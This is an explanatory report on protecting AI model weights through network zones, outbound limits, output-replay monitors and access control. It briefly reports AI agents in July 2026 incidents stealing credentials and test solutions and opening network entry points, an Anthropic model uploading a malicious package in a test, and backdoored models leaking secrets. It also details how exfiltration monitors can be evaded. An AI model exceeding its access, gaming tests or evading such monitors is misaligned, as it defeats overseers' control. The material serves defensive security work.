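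A company with public customers has good reason to separate training, storage and inference, although this goes further than the draft's description of enclaves. An inference server handles text from anyone who pays, and an intruder who takes one over should be able to reach only the model it serves. Unreleased models need their own inference servers, which accept requests from researchers and the evaluation zone but not from the public gateway.

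Experiments that models design and run themselves are a harder case, because reviewing every line of code would defeat the purpose. Thiergart and colleagues keep the model's weights in the enclave and run the code it writes outside, on confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. Code in the table's evaluation zone should likewise run on different hardware from the weights, so that an intruder who escapes a virtual machine doesn't end up on the machine that stores the weights.

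The draft standard also requires a staging area for external data, physically separate from internal systems. All of it stays there until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags, or at least a sample of it. The requirement covers prompts, code, images and configuration files as well as training data, since any of them could carry an attack on a model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content prepared by a sophisticated adversary. Screening reduces the risk, but the training zone still has to limit what a malicious file could do if it gets through.

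The control plane needs its own network. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, recommends putting the management network in the most sensitive tier and protecting checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. The management network also reaches the small controllers built into servers, which let an administrator restart or reconfigure a machine even if its operating system has stopped. Administrators should connect to this network from dedicated machines that they don't use for email.

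One control plane for all eight zones would recreate the problem at Hugging Face, where a single connector account had rights in several clusters. It seems safer to run one set of schedulers and administrator accounts for the zones that hold weights and another for the zones that run untrusted code. This is somewhat less efficient, because a company can't then move idle machines freely between the two groups.

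### Shared storage, fast links and physical isolation

Shared storage can undermine the separation between zones. Many cluster file systems rely on the connected machines to enforce file permissions, so a firewall between data workers and training nodes achieves little if both use the same file system. The owner can give each zone its own file system or use a storage service that checks every request itself. If two zones have to exchange files, one should have write-only access and the other read-only access, and neither should administer the storage.

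Traffic on the fast links between accelerators can bypass the operating system's kernel, so host firewalls and cluster network policies may never process it. Unless the link hardware can enforce a division, it is prudent to treat all the machines on one such network as a single zone and run only work of the same sensitivity on them. An untrusted evaluation should not run on spare nodes in a training cluster while those links connect the nodes to the rest of the cluster.

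Better hardware could divide these networks more finely. Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that verify one another's identity before exchanging data, encrypt the traffic between them and prevent the host machine from accessing their memory. An intruder with root access on the host would then find only encrypted data. Current products don't fully provide this protection. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't cover physical attacks. Such features take years to build, so an AI developer that wants them has to influence chip makers long before buying the chips.

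Physical isolation is the strongest form of separation. An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so an intruder on the internet can't reach it through a badly written firewall rule. The draft standard puts the whole protected network inside Red Zones, which are rooms with shielding against radio emissions, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Black Zones can be in the same building but have no network path to the protected information.

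A Red Zone network may cover several sites, joined by links that pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. But each Weight Enclave must stay in one facility. The draft also caps the traffic that can leave an enclave, so large transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted physical media. Its drafters acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible, and they list the security of long-distance links as an open question.

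Few companies could run everything behind an air gap. A public chatbot needs some connection to the public, and Gambo and Almulhem describe physical segmentation as costly, inflexible and sometimes impractical for large, fast-changing networks. An air gap also does not remove the danger from insiders or files that people carry in. A developer can still use physical separation selectively, with dedicated switches for the management network and separate machines for untrusted code.

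### A worked example with 100 hosts

Suppose a small developer has 100 hosts (machines on its network): 40 office laptops, 25 training nodes, 15 data-processing workers, 15 inference servers and 5 weight-storage machines. In a flat network, each host can open a connection to the other 99. That gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs, counting each direction separately.

If the firewalls permit traffic only within zones, the number of permitted pairs is

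40 × 39 + 25 × 24 + 15 × 14 + 15 × 14 + 5 × 4 = 2,600,

or 26% of the original. A working network would need some routes between zones as well, such as from training to storage, but they are left out here to keep the arithmetic simple.

Dube (2026) proposes this share as a general measure in *How segmented is my network?*, calling it flatness and the remainder, 74% in this case, segmentedness. Multiplying flatness by the number of other hosts gives the average number that an intruder on a random machine can contact directly, which here falls from 99 to 26. An owner who can't list every rule can estimate flatness by testing random pairs of hosts. Testing 97 pairs gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

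Now the developer adds a package server, from which all the machines get their software, and lets it exchange traffic with every host. This adds 200 permitted pairs. The share of pairs that are permitted barely changes, at 2,800 out of 101 × 100 = 10,100, or just under 28%, but every host is now at most two steps from every other. An intruder on a laptop who takes over the package server can then contact the weight storage.

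| Design | Permitted pairs | Share of all pairs | Other machines within two steps of a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 9,900 | 100% | 99 |
| Five closed zones | 2,600 | 26% | 39 |
| Five zones and one shared package server | 2,800 | 28% | 100 |
| Five zones, each with its own package server | 2,800 | 26% | 40 |

The shared server creates a transitive path, a route between two separated zones through a third system that both can reach. Dube states that the measure does not account for movement in several steps. The measure's sampling error is also much larger than the change from 26% to 28%, so a random test would probably miss the new server.

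Even where the network permits a connection, an intruder still needs a flaw or a credential at each step. But package servers, backup systems, monitoring tools and login services all tend to connect to everything, and an attacker needs only one of them to be weak. Since July 2026, OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment. A useful test for any zone plan is whether it meets the goal of OpenAI's new network controls, which are designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough, by itself, to reach the internet or another internal network.

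Giving each zone its own package server removes the shared route, as the last row of the table shows. If the five servers fetch their packages from a common source that can't open connections to them, and check signatures made on a separate machine, an intruder at the source can't easily pass altered software to all the zones. Keeping the shared server and only forbidding it to open connections would help less, because every host would still install whatever it supplied.

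In the closed-zone design, blocking traffic between laptops would remove 1,560 of the 2,600 pairs and cut the share from 26% to about 11%. This is worth doing, but it would leave the weight storage as exposed as before, because those five machines account for only 20 of the pairs. A developer worried about theft should start from the weight storage and work backwards, listing every system that can reach it, then every system that can reach those. The list should include shared services and administrator accounts.

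### Upkeep and the cost to research

Fine-grained rules go out of date quickly at an AI developer, and they block people's work until someone updates them. If every new kind of experiment needs a firewall change, researchers will wait, ask for broad exceptions or set up an unapproved server. After a few years of exceptions, the network may be nearly flat again, even though the diagram still shows eight zones.

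CISA warns that small segments are hard to develop, deploy and maintain, while large ones are easier to manage but need more monitoring because an intruder has more room to move. Rose and colleagues note that a policy based on incomplete knowledge will usually fail by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI has reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter environments. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use internet tools, and it had to examine each workload before letting it resume. A significant number of workloads involving its Astra model were still paused in mid-August.

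Automatic policy generation can do some of the upkeep. Gambo and Almulhem review several systems that do this. AutoSeg reads the configuration files of cloud services to find which services depend on which others, and writes rules to match. Another system infers each machine's role from its traffic. Their own system groups traffic in industrial networks by its behaviour, and on a public dataset the groups in its best version matched the known labels almost perfectly, with a purity of 0.999. That figure probably wouldn't carry over to research clusters, which change much faster than factories. Reading configuration files looks more promising for AI work, because a job request already has to specify much of what the job needs. It also avoids the risk, present when a system learns from traffic, of learning an intruder's traffic as normal.

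Software can apply rules quickly as well as write them. In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network*, Raval, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a commercial tool to move robots flagged as infected into a quarantine segment while healthy machines kept working. All 17 test messages to a quarantined robot failed. The laboratory network had only three robots, and the team set the infection flags themselves instead of testing a detector. One of the researchers worked for the tool's vendor. The study shows that automatic isolation is feasible, but not that it would work on a busy training cluster.

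Observe-only trials reduce the disruption when a new rule takes effect. The enforcement point records traffic that the rule would block but lets it through, so the owner can find forgotten dependencies before blocking them breaks someone's experiment. One organisation in CISA's examples refined its policies this way, and had a pilot group of users test each system. Rose and colleagues recommend enforcing a few basic rules even during the trial, such as refusing logins that fail multi-factor authentication. The trial needs an end date, because the new boundary blocks almost nothing while the trial runs.

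A developer can limit the burden by starting with the weight store. This departs a little from the usual advice. Rose and colleagues suggest starting with a low-risk process, and CISA suggests starting with whatever is easiest to move. The weight store is a high-value system, but only a few kinds of machine need to connect to it, and those connections change less often than researchers' experiments. The team could practise on a minor service first and then protect the weights, leaving looser rules in the development zone for longer. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar trade-off, with very strict rules inside the enclaves and room for quick experiments outside them.

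The rules will still need maintenance. CISA suggests defining and testing them as part of installing each application, so that a change to the application prompts a change to its permitted traffic. Giving every exception an owner and an expiry date would also help, because the connection would close if nobody renewed the exception.

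## How can outbound traffic be limited so that weights and data stay inside?

An intruder who reaches the model weights still has to get them out of the organisation. Limits on egress, the traffic that leaves a zone or the organisation, can stop a theft even after the internal boundaries have failed. They also hinder the earlier stages of an attack, because an intruder usually needs an outside connection to send commands to compromised machines and collect data from them. They help much less against an intruder who wants to alter or delete a model, since neither requires sending much data out.

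### Permitted destinations and inspection

Default deny can limit outbound traffic much as it limits traffic between zones. Each kind of machine has a list of permitted outside destinations, which can be empty for a machine that stores weights but may need dozens of entries for one that collects training data. Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked the outside organisations that test its pre-release models' hacking skills to permit only one outside connection by default, to the interface the test uses to send requests to the model. The credentials for that interface stay outside the test environment, and the tester has to verify the setup before every evaluation.

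An allowlist entry can permit more than intended. Many companies store files with the same few cloud providers, so a rule that lets a training job save files to the company's storage account may also let an intruder save them to their own account. The rule has to specify the account as well as the provider. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a control of this kind, which uses the cloud provider's policy settings to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

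Cloud storage also creates a way around the egress firewall. An intruder with a stolen token could download files from the provider to their own computer, and the traffic would never pass through the company's network. Anthropic therefore rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

An inspecting gateway examines the content of permitted traffic. It accepts the internal machine's connection itself, decrypts and checks what the machine sent, and opens a second connection to the destination. It can therefore block a large binary file that a list of allowed destinations would let through. However, the gateway can read all the traffic it handles, which makes it a target, and an intruder can encrypt or disguise a file before sending it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference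 to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, discuss two simple filters for text that leaves a model server. One looks for suspicious patterns such as long runs of numbers, and the other uses a language model to flag improbable text. An intruder can evade the pattern filter by turning the numbers into words and, with more care, can evade both filters by hiding data in natural-looking text.

### Volume alarms and bandwidth caps

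A file's size is harder to disguise than its content. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a speed that a single server can easily reach. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), it takes 93 days.

A thief could first shrink the file by storing each parameter in two bits instead of eight. This would probably reduce the model's quality, but it would cut the file to 250 gigabytes (GB), which would take 23 days to steal at 1 Mbit/s.

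| Outbound speed | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

A bandwidth cap slows theft rather than preventing it, which gives defenders time to notice and stop it. How low the cap should be depends on how quickly they respond. At Hugging Face in July 2026, the intruding agents were in production for about two days before the security team cut them off. A cap of 100 Mbit/s would be little help to a defender that slow, because 250 GB could leave within a day. For the same 250 GB to take at least 30 days, the cap has to be below 0.8 Mbit/s.

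Volume alarms complement the cap. An alarm flags traffic that is unusual for a machine or zone, but somebody has to act on it, and an intruder can try to stay below the threshold. The cap limits traffic even if nobody is watching. A steady leak of 1 Mbit/s adds up to 10.8 GB a day, which would be easy to notice on a weight-storage machine that normally sends nothing outside, but almost invisible in the total traffic of a large company.

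The cap has to apply to the combined outbound traffic of all the machines. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 1 Mbit/s, the combined speed would be 10 Gbit/s, and the theft would again take 13 minutes.

The limit also has to sit at the outer edge of the zones that use weights. If it sat between weight storage and the inference servers, a new server would need three months to load the model. Legitimate transfers to other sites are harder to accommodate. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as directly, which presumably requires copies of the weights in several places. A developer that distributes its models this way needs either a fast route reserved for such transfers, with its own approvals and monitoring,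 or encrypted disks that people carry between sites.

### Anthropic's controls since 2025

Anthropic introduced caps of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the bandwidth controls preliminary and more experimental than the rest of the programme, which mostly followed established practice.

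The company expected to eventually reach a limit low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems, but it did not claim to be there yet. It also reported a more immediate benefit. To set any limit, its staff first had to find out which data left its systems and why, and this made them better at detecting and responding to intrusions. That seems plausible, and it would also apply to a smaller developer whose models aren't worth a determined thief's time.

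Anthropic still listed the controls in February 2026, now to make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the actual limit, so outsiders can't work out how long it would delay a theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's next risk report, includes bandwidth limits among ten listed controls for weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. In the same year, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a wider hardening programme.

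The 2025 report also raised the possibility that weights would eventually have to move to air-gapped networks, and presented the bandwidth limits as a step towards that. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had done little work on the physical security such a network would need. It now plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. It has not published the productivity figures, which would be among the most useful evidence for other developers.

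### Hidden data in a model's answers

A public AI service has to send out a great deal of data. For example, a service that returns a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes of text each, would send 4 TB a day, or an average of 370 Mbit/s. A company-wide cap of 1 Mbit/s would shut the service down, while a cap high enough for the service would let 1 TB of weights out in six hours.

The tight cap must therefore apply to the zones that hold weights, not to the whole company. Inference servers can send answers to users through a separate gateway that accepts only text and matches every answer to a request. All other traffic from those servers can then be as restricted as traffic from the weight store. An intruder who controls an inference server could still get weights out by hiding pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography.

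Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect data hidden in a model's answers by checking how the server chose its words. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one with the help of a random number. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the company can record. Another server with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. If an intruder picked different tokens to encode data, the answers won't match. In the proposed system, a trusted server replays a random sample of answers and reports suspicious differences to the security team. The replay takes fairly little compute, because the trusted server already has the complete answer and can calculate the probabilities for every position in one pass.

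Even a server that hasn't been compromised won't always match the checker's output, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding errors can change which of two closely ranked tokens is chosen. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in these tokens. If the checker would accept *A* different tokens at some position, the intruder can send at most log₂ *A* bits there, which is one bit for two acceptable tokens and zero for one. Adding this up over an answer gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever method the intruder uses to hide the data.

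Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker cut the information an intruder could send to below 0.5%, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB of text a day would then take over 200 days instead of one. The trillion-token service sends four times as much, so the theft would take about 50 days instead of six hours, or 12 or 13 days with fourfold compression. That is a large improvement, but the defenders still have to act on the warnings.

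False alarms may be the harder problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in their abstract but as 10⁻²% in their list of contributions, a hundredfold difference. In a trillion tokens, the lower rate would produce 100 million false alarms and the higher one 10 billion. Checking only a sample of messages reduces these numbers. At 2 kilobytes per message, 1 TB of text a day is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried hidden data, checking one message in 5,000 would still include about 1,000 of those. But the paper deliberately leaves each company to decide how many suspicious tokens, from which users or machines, should count as an attack.

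Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this gap with a running score. It starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding would not easily explain, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ controls how far a single answer can move the score. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers. On honest traffic the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for a bad estimate of *q*, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. In practice the monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

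The researchers tested the monitor on 1,000 resampled streams of 250 answers for each of four models. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It never raised the alarm on honest traffic. The researchers also tested the earlier classifier, raising an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. This missed the attack entirely and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The test is somewhat unfair to the earlier work, which had not proposed such an alarm, but it confirms that a company can't simply react to single tokens.

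An intruder who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to choices that were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every stream, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected nothing within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. An intruder who controlled the whole trillion-token service and leaked at that rate could extract 3.8 GB a day, and would need about nine months to extract 1 TB. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Output checking can therefore protect weights much better than passwords and keys, which should be kept off inference servers if at all possible.

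The guarantee also depends on honest traffic staying similar to the traffic used to calibrate the monitor. New kinds of prompts and software updates, both constant in a busy service, may require recalibration. The approach also assumes that the checking server can be trusted, that nobody can alter the logs, and that an intruder can't predict which answers the company will replay. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so it must be protected too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that it could be largely air-gapped, since it doesn't have to answer users.

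An Anthropic employee co-wrote both papers, and by October 2026 the company was running a related prototype on its production service that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also signs all of its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the original purpose as detecting attackers who modify a model after training. The same check should also make it harder to hide data in answers, but Anthropic has not reported how well it does this.

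A replay can't help if the model itself has been tampered with. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes a bank that runs an open model on its own machines to keep confidential data inside. If someone has tampered with the model through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), it can encode secrets from its prompts in text that the bank then publishes, and the attacker only has to read that text. A server that replays the tampered model would produce the same words and detect nothing wrong, and no egress rule would block text that the bank means to publish. The bank would need a trustworthy copy of the original model for comparison, or a way to detect the tampering in the model's internal workings.

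### Packages and web data

Researchers want outbound access because their programs depend on public software packages and some experiments need web pages. The usual compromise is a mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages, and a cache that does the same for web pages. Research machines then contact only these servers.

Before July 2026, OpenAI's research containers fetched packages from an internal mirror, which reduced their direct contact with the internet and made downloads more reliable. Some containers could also read web content through a central cache. In July, models under test reached the public internet mainly through the mirror.

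A mirror of this kind is a transitive path, since it accepts requests from inside and makes connections outside. One remedy is to split it into two servers. A collecting server with internet access can fetch packages from an approved list, and a serving server without internet access can distribute them. Research machines would be able to contact only the serving server, which could not send requests to the collecting server. Researchers would then have to wait for someone to approve each new package, a significant drawback in a field where people try new software every week.

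Copies can also be harmful, because machines may accept a malicious package more readily if it comes from an internal address. Holding new packages back for a few days would prevent some of this harm. For example, the malicious package that an Anthropic model uploaded to a public library in a test was online for only about an hour. But the delay would also hold up urgent security fixes, so the owner needs a faster procedure for those.

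Web access is harder to make safe, because even a request to read a page sends information out. The page's address can contain data, which the website's operator can record. A cache avoids this only if it serves stored pages and never fetches new ones on demand. For training data, a developer can collect pages in bulk on separate machines and bring them in after screening. Experiments in which a model browses the live web can't work that way, and should probably run on machines that hold no weights or valuable credentials.

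### OpenAI's redesigned research network

OpenAI concluded that no single control should be considered fully reliable. It now wants several independent controls for each security objective, so that an intruder has to defeat all of them. Making the controls independent is the hard part. Two firewalls that take their rules from the same configuration system are barely independent, because a single stolen administrator account could open both.

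The redesign restricts outbound traffic from research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. OpenAI is also limiting indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links to other networks. High-risk work, including untrusted code, may not reach the internet either directly or through another system. It can use only a cached web service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research may use the same service, including to fetch live pages, but OpenAI decides this case by case.

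Untrusted model-written code must run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network isolation, one for the sandbox that confines the code and one for the cluster underneath. If an intruder breaks out of the sandbox, the cluster's rules should still block the connection. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that this code can still contact, so that none of them offers an easier way out.

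Additional controls are meant to prevent a workload or compromised service from changing its own network boundary or creating a new outbound path. They respond to a failure in July, when agents used stolen control-plane credentials to open new entry points to OpenAI's cloud network. Permitted connections are also monitored for intrusions, signs of data theft and unusual volume.

OpenAI describes much of this as work in progress. The plan relies more on closing outbound routes than on limiting the traffic through them, and it mentions alarms on volume but no bandwidth cap like Anthropic's. That priority seems right for its research clusters, because the agents in July mostly took credentials and test solutions, which are small enough to pass under almost any cap. A cap is still worth adding wherever the weights are stored, in case an unknown route stays open.

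The case-by-case approvals are likely to be the weak point. Slow approvals would create the same pressure for exceptions as strict rules between zones, and quick ones may involve little checking. OpenAI could reduce requests by stocking the cache and the mirror with what most projects need, which would give reviewers more time for the few experiments that must reach the live internet.

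## Which people, programs and AI agents should be able to reach a model?

Even a company with a well-divided network has to leave some routes to its models open, because researchers have to run the models and servers have to load them. Access control restricts who and what can use those routes through two separate checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that person or program may carry out the requested action.

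Authentication and authorisation were both weak in an incident at Anthropic in April 2026. ai.rud.is recounts that contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. Authentication was weak because the key worked for anyone who had it, and authorisation was too broad because the key gave access to more models than the contractors' work required.

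### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Least privilege is hard to apply because somebody has to work out what access each task needs. Role-based access control simplifies this by attaching rights to jobs instead of individuals. One role might let evaluation staff send prompts to unreleased models, while another lets storage administrators move encrypted weight files but not decrypt them. When someone joins the evaluation team, an administrator assigns one role instead of granting each right separately.

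Roles tend to accumulate rights, however. If one of 20 evaluators needs to read a training log, the quickest solution is to add that right to the role, which also gives it to the other 19. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for AI agents, describes broad role-based rights as a persistent problem that modern access systems don't automatically solve.

Attribute-based access control decides each request using facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances. A rule might let researchers read a checkpoint if they belong to the project that produced it, are using an up-to-date company laptop and make the request before the project ends. If any of these conditions stops being true, they lose access without anyone editing a list. But it is hard to see who has access to a given file, because this depends on records in several systems. An intruder who can edit the staff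 directory can also give themselves the attributes they need to get access.

The Next Generation Access Control standard puts users, files, attributes and rules into a single graph, which should make such questions easier to answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), considers it among other standards. A smaller developer could reasonably use roles for most systems and add attributes only for the weights.

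### Logins, devices and time limits for staff

Attackers often steal logins by sending staff to a fake login page. A code from a phone gives little protection, because the user can type it into the fake page and the thief can then enter it on the real one. A hardware security key gives much better protection because it signs each login together with the website's address, so a signature made for a fake address doesn't work on the real site. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists such keys among its protections for model weights. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights, and employees' devices can run only pre-approved software.

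These controls help little if an intruder takes over a laptop after its user has logged in, so control-plane administrators need dedicated machines. A virtual machine on an everyday laptop is a poor substitute, because an intruder who controls the laptop can watch the screen and type into the virtual machine. It is safer to use the secure machine as the main device and open email in an isolated environment elsewhere.

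A company can also reduce standing access (rights that are always active) by granting rights on request for a limited time. Suppose 20 engineers have permanent rights to the weight store but each needs them for only two hours a week. Limiting their rights to those hours would cut total access from 3,360 account-hours a week (20 × 168) to 40, or 1.2% of the original. A thief who steals one of these logins at a random moment probably can't open the store with it. Anthropic applies a related limit by making privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour.

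Someone with a stolen login could still use it to request access, so another person has to check the request. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights and other sensitive resources. An intruder or a dishonest employee then has to take over a second account or deceive a colleague.

Two-person approval works only if the second person understands what they are approving. The request should specify the files, the purpose and the duration, and the approver should see it on their own device. If a team receives 50 requests a day, its approvers will probably stop reading them. It seems better to reserve two-person approval for rare and dangerous actions, such as copying weights, changing who can read them or switching off a log. The people who administer the approval system also need a second person's approval, or they could grant themselves any access.

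If the login service fails, the administrators who need to repair it may be unable to log in, so organisations keep a few emergency accounts that work without it. These accounts bypass most of the usual protections. Their credentials should be stored offline and divided between two people, any use should alert the security team immediately, and the account's owner should replace the credentials afterwards. Few emergencies require reading the weights, so an emergency account can be allowed to restore the login service but not to open the weight store. Organisations should test these accounts regularly, because a system upgrade can break an account that nobody uses.

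When an employee leaves, the company has to close their account, end open sessions and revoke tokens. It also has to change any shared passwords they knew and find a new owner for the automated jobs they set up. Changes of role are easier to overlook. The new manager asks for new rights, but nobody asks to remove the old ones, partly because the employee may still be helping their former team. After three moves, a researcher could have the rights of four teams. The company can prevent this by linking access to the staff record, so that old rights end automatically after a short handover unless someone renews them.

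### Credentials for programs

Programs need to authenticate too, and a large company may run far more programs than it has employees. The easiest way to let a program authenticate is to give it a permanent key. NIST points out that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that anyone who finds one can use it. Developers also put keys in source code. Deleting a key from the current version leaves it in the repository's earlier versions, so the owner has to revoke it.

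Workload identity makes most permanent keys unnecessary. Booth and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to programs, and SPIRE, software that implements it. When a program starts, a service on the same machine checks facts about it, such as which container it is in and which service account it uses. If these match a registered entry, the program gets a certificate that might last an hour and that the service renews automatically. The program uses the certificate to prove its identity to the weight store, so no developer has to copy a password into a file.

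A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly, since one found in last month's log will no longer work. But an intruder who still controls the program can keep getting new ones. A thief can also use a stolen token while it is valid, unless the system ties it to a private key that the program must use to sign each request. NIST notes that this method can prevent many kinds of token theft from succeeding. A company can limit the damage further by dividing a program's rights among several credentials. Anthropic's documentation describes a connection for its coding agent, Claude Code, that uses several short-lived credentials, each with one purpose and its own expiry.

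All of this makes the issuing service more valuable to an attacker. At Hugging Face, the intruder could forge identity tokens because a compromised program could reach the signing key. The issuing service should therefore run in the control plane, and its signing key should be kept in a hardware device that signs without releasing the key.

Secrets are also exposed while programs use them. A program has to hold a password or key in memory, where an intruder with root access can read it, and a crash report may save a copy to disk. The company can avoid this by keeping the secret in a broker, a separate service that adds it to approved requests after they leave the program's machine. An intruder who takes over the program can still misuse the broker for a while, but can't steal the secret.

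A machine's own credentials are a more common weakness. As at Hugging Face, a program on a cloud node can often fetch the node's credential from an internal address. A program that collects logs might have no right to read weights through its own service account, but could still read them with the credential of a node that also loads models. The owner should give node credentials as few rights as possible, block ordinary programs from the internal address and give each program its own identity. An intruder with root access could still take the identities of other programs on the node, so the most sensitive jobs also need separate machines.

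### A worked example of hidden access

Suppose a company's access list names eight people who may read the weight store. An automated pipeline that prepares models for release also reads the store through a service account, and thirty other engineers can change the pipeline's code. The pipeline runs on shared nodes with a credential that grants read access to the store, and 60 other programs on those nodes can use that credential.

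Any of the 30 engineers could change the pipeline to copy the weights somewhere else, so 8 + 30 = 38 people have effective access. So do 61 machine identities, which are the pipeline's service account and the 60 programs. An intruder who takes over any of these people's logins or any of the programs may be able to read the weights, although the access list has only eight names and one service account.

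The company first requires a second engineer to review every change to the pipeline. None of the 30 can alter it alone, so the number of people who can reach the weights by themselves falls to eight. The company then moves the pipeline to dedicated nodes and removes the shared nodes' permission to read the store. This leaves the pipeline's service account as the only machine identity with access to the store.

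| Arrangement | People who can reach the weights alone | Machine identities with access |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 38 | 61 |
| Second reviewer for the pipeline | 8 | 61 |
| Second reviewer and dedicated nodes | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with a second approver for the eight readers | 0 | 1 |

The company needs both changes, because if it added only the reviewer, anyone who could alter one of the other 60 programs could still use the node credential. The count of 38 excludes these people, so the true number in the original design may be higher.

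Two engineers could also work together, or an intruder could steal two logins. With 30 engineers, there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 possible pairs. If at least one of the two must be among five designated owners of the pipeline, the number of pairs falls to 135. This is a modest improvement, but the company can also give those five accounts extra protection.

Real systems have other routes like this. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to start programs in a namespace, a named subdivision of a cluster, includes the rights of every service account there. If 12 more people could start jobs in the pipeline's namespace, they would have effective access without being able to change its code. The guide also warns that anyone who can list stored secrets can read their contents, and that anyone who can run a privileged container can gain access to the node.

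An audit of the weight store should therefore find out who can change, start or impersonate each program with access. With the remedies in place, every urgent fix to the pipeline has to wait for a reviewer, and the dedicated nodes may stand idle when no model is due for release.

### Running a model without reading its weights

Most staff can work through a server that holds the weights, accepts prompts and returns only the model's answers. Someone who steals one of their logins then cannot download the model unless the server has a flaw.

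Some researchers need more than a model's answers. Those who study its internal workings examine the numbers it calculates at each step, and those who fine-tune it need to change its weights. The server can offer these as fixed operations, such as starting a fine-tuning job on a chosen dataset and storing the result in the protected zone. If it instead lets researchers run any code where the weights are stored, they can read the weights.

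The volume of data is another difficulty. If a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, it creates 2 MB of internal data per token, or 2 GB for a 1,000-token text. Returning all of it would require a much higher egress limit and could reveal something about the weights. Running the analysis on the server and returning only a summary is usually better, although it gives researchers less freedom to explore.

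An interface restricts researchers but does not protect the weights from whoever administers the server. Confidential computing is meant to protect them by running the model in an area of memory that the processor encrypts and the host's operating system can't read. The company stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. When an inference program starts in the protected area, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on a list of approved software, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.

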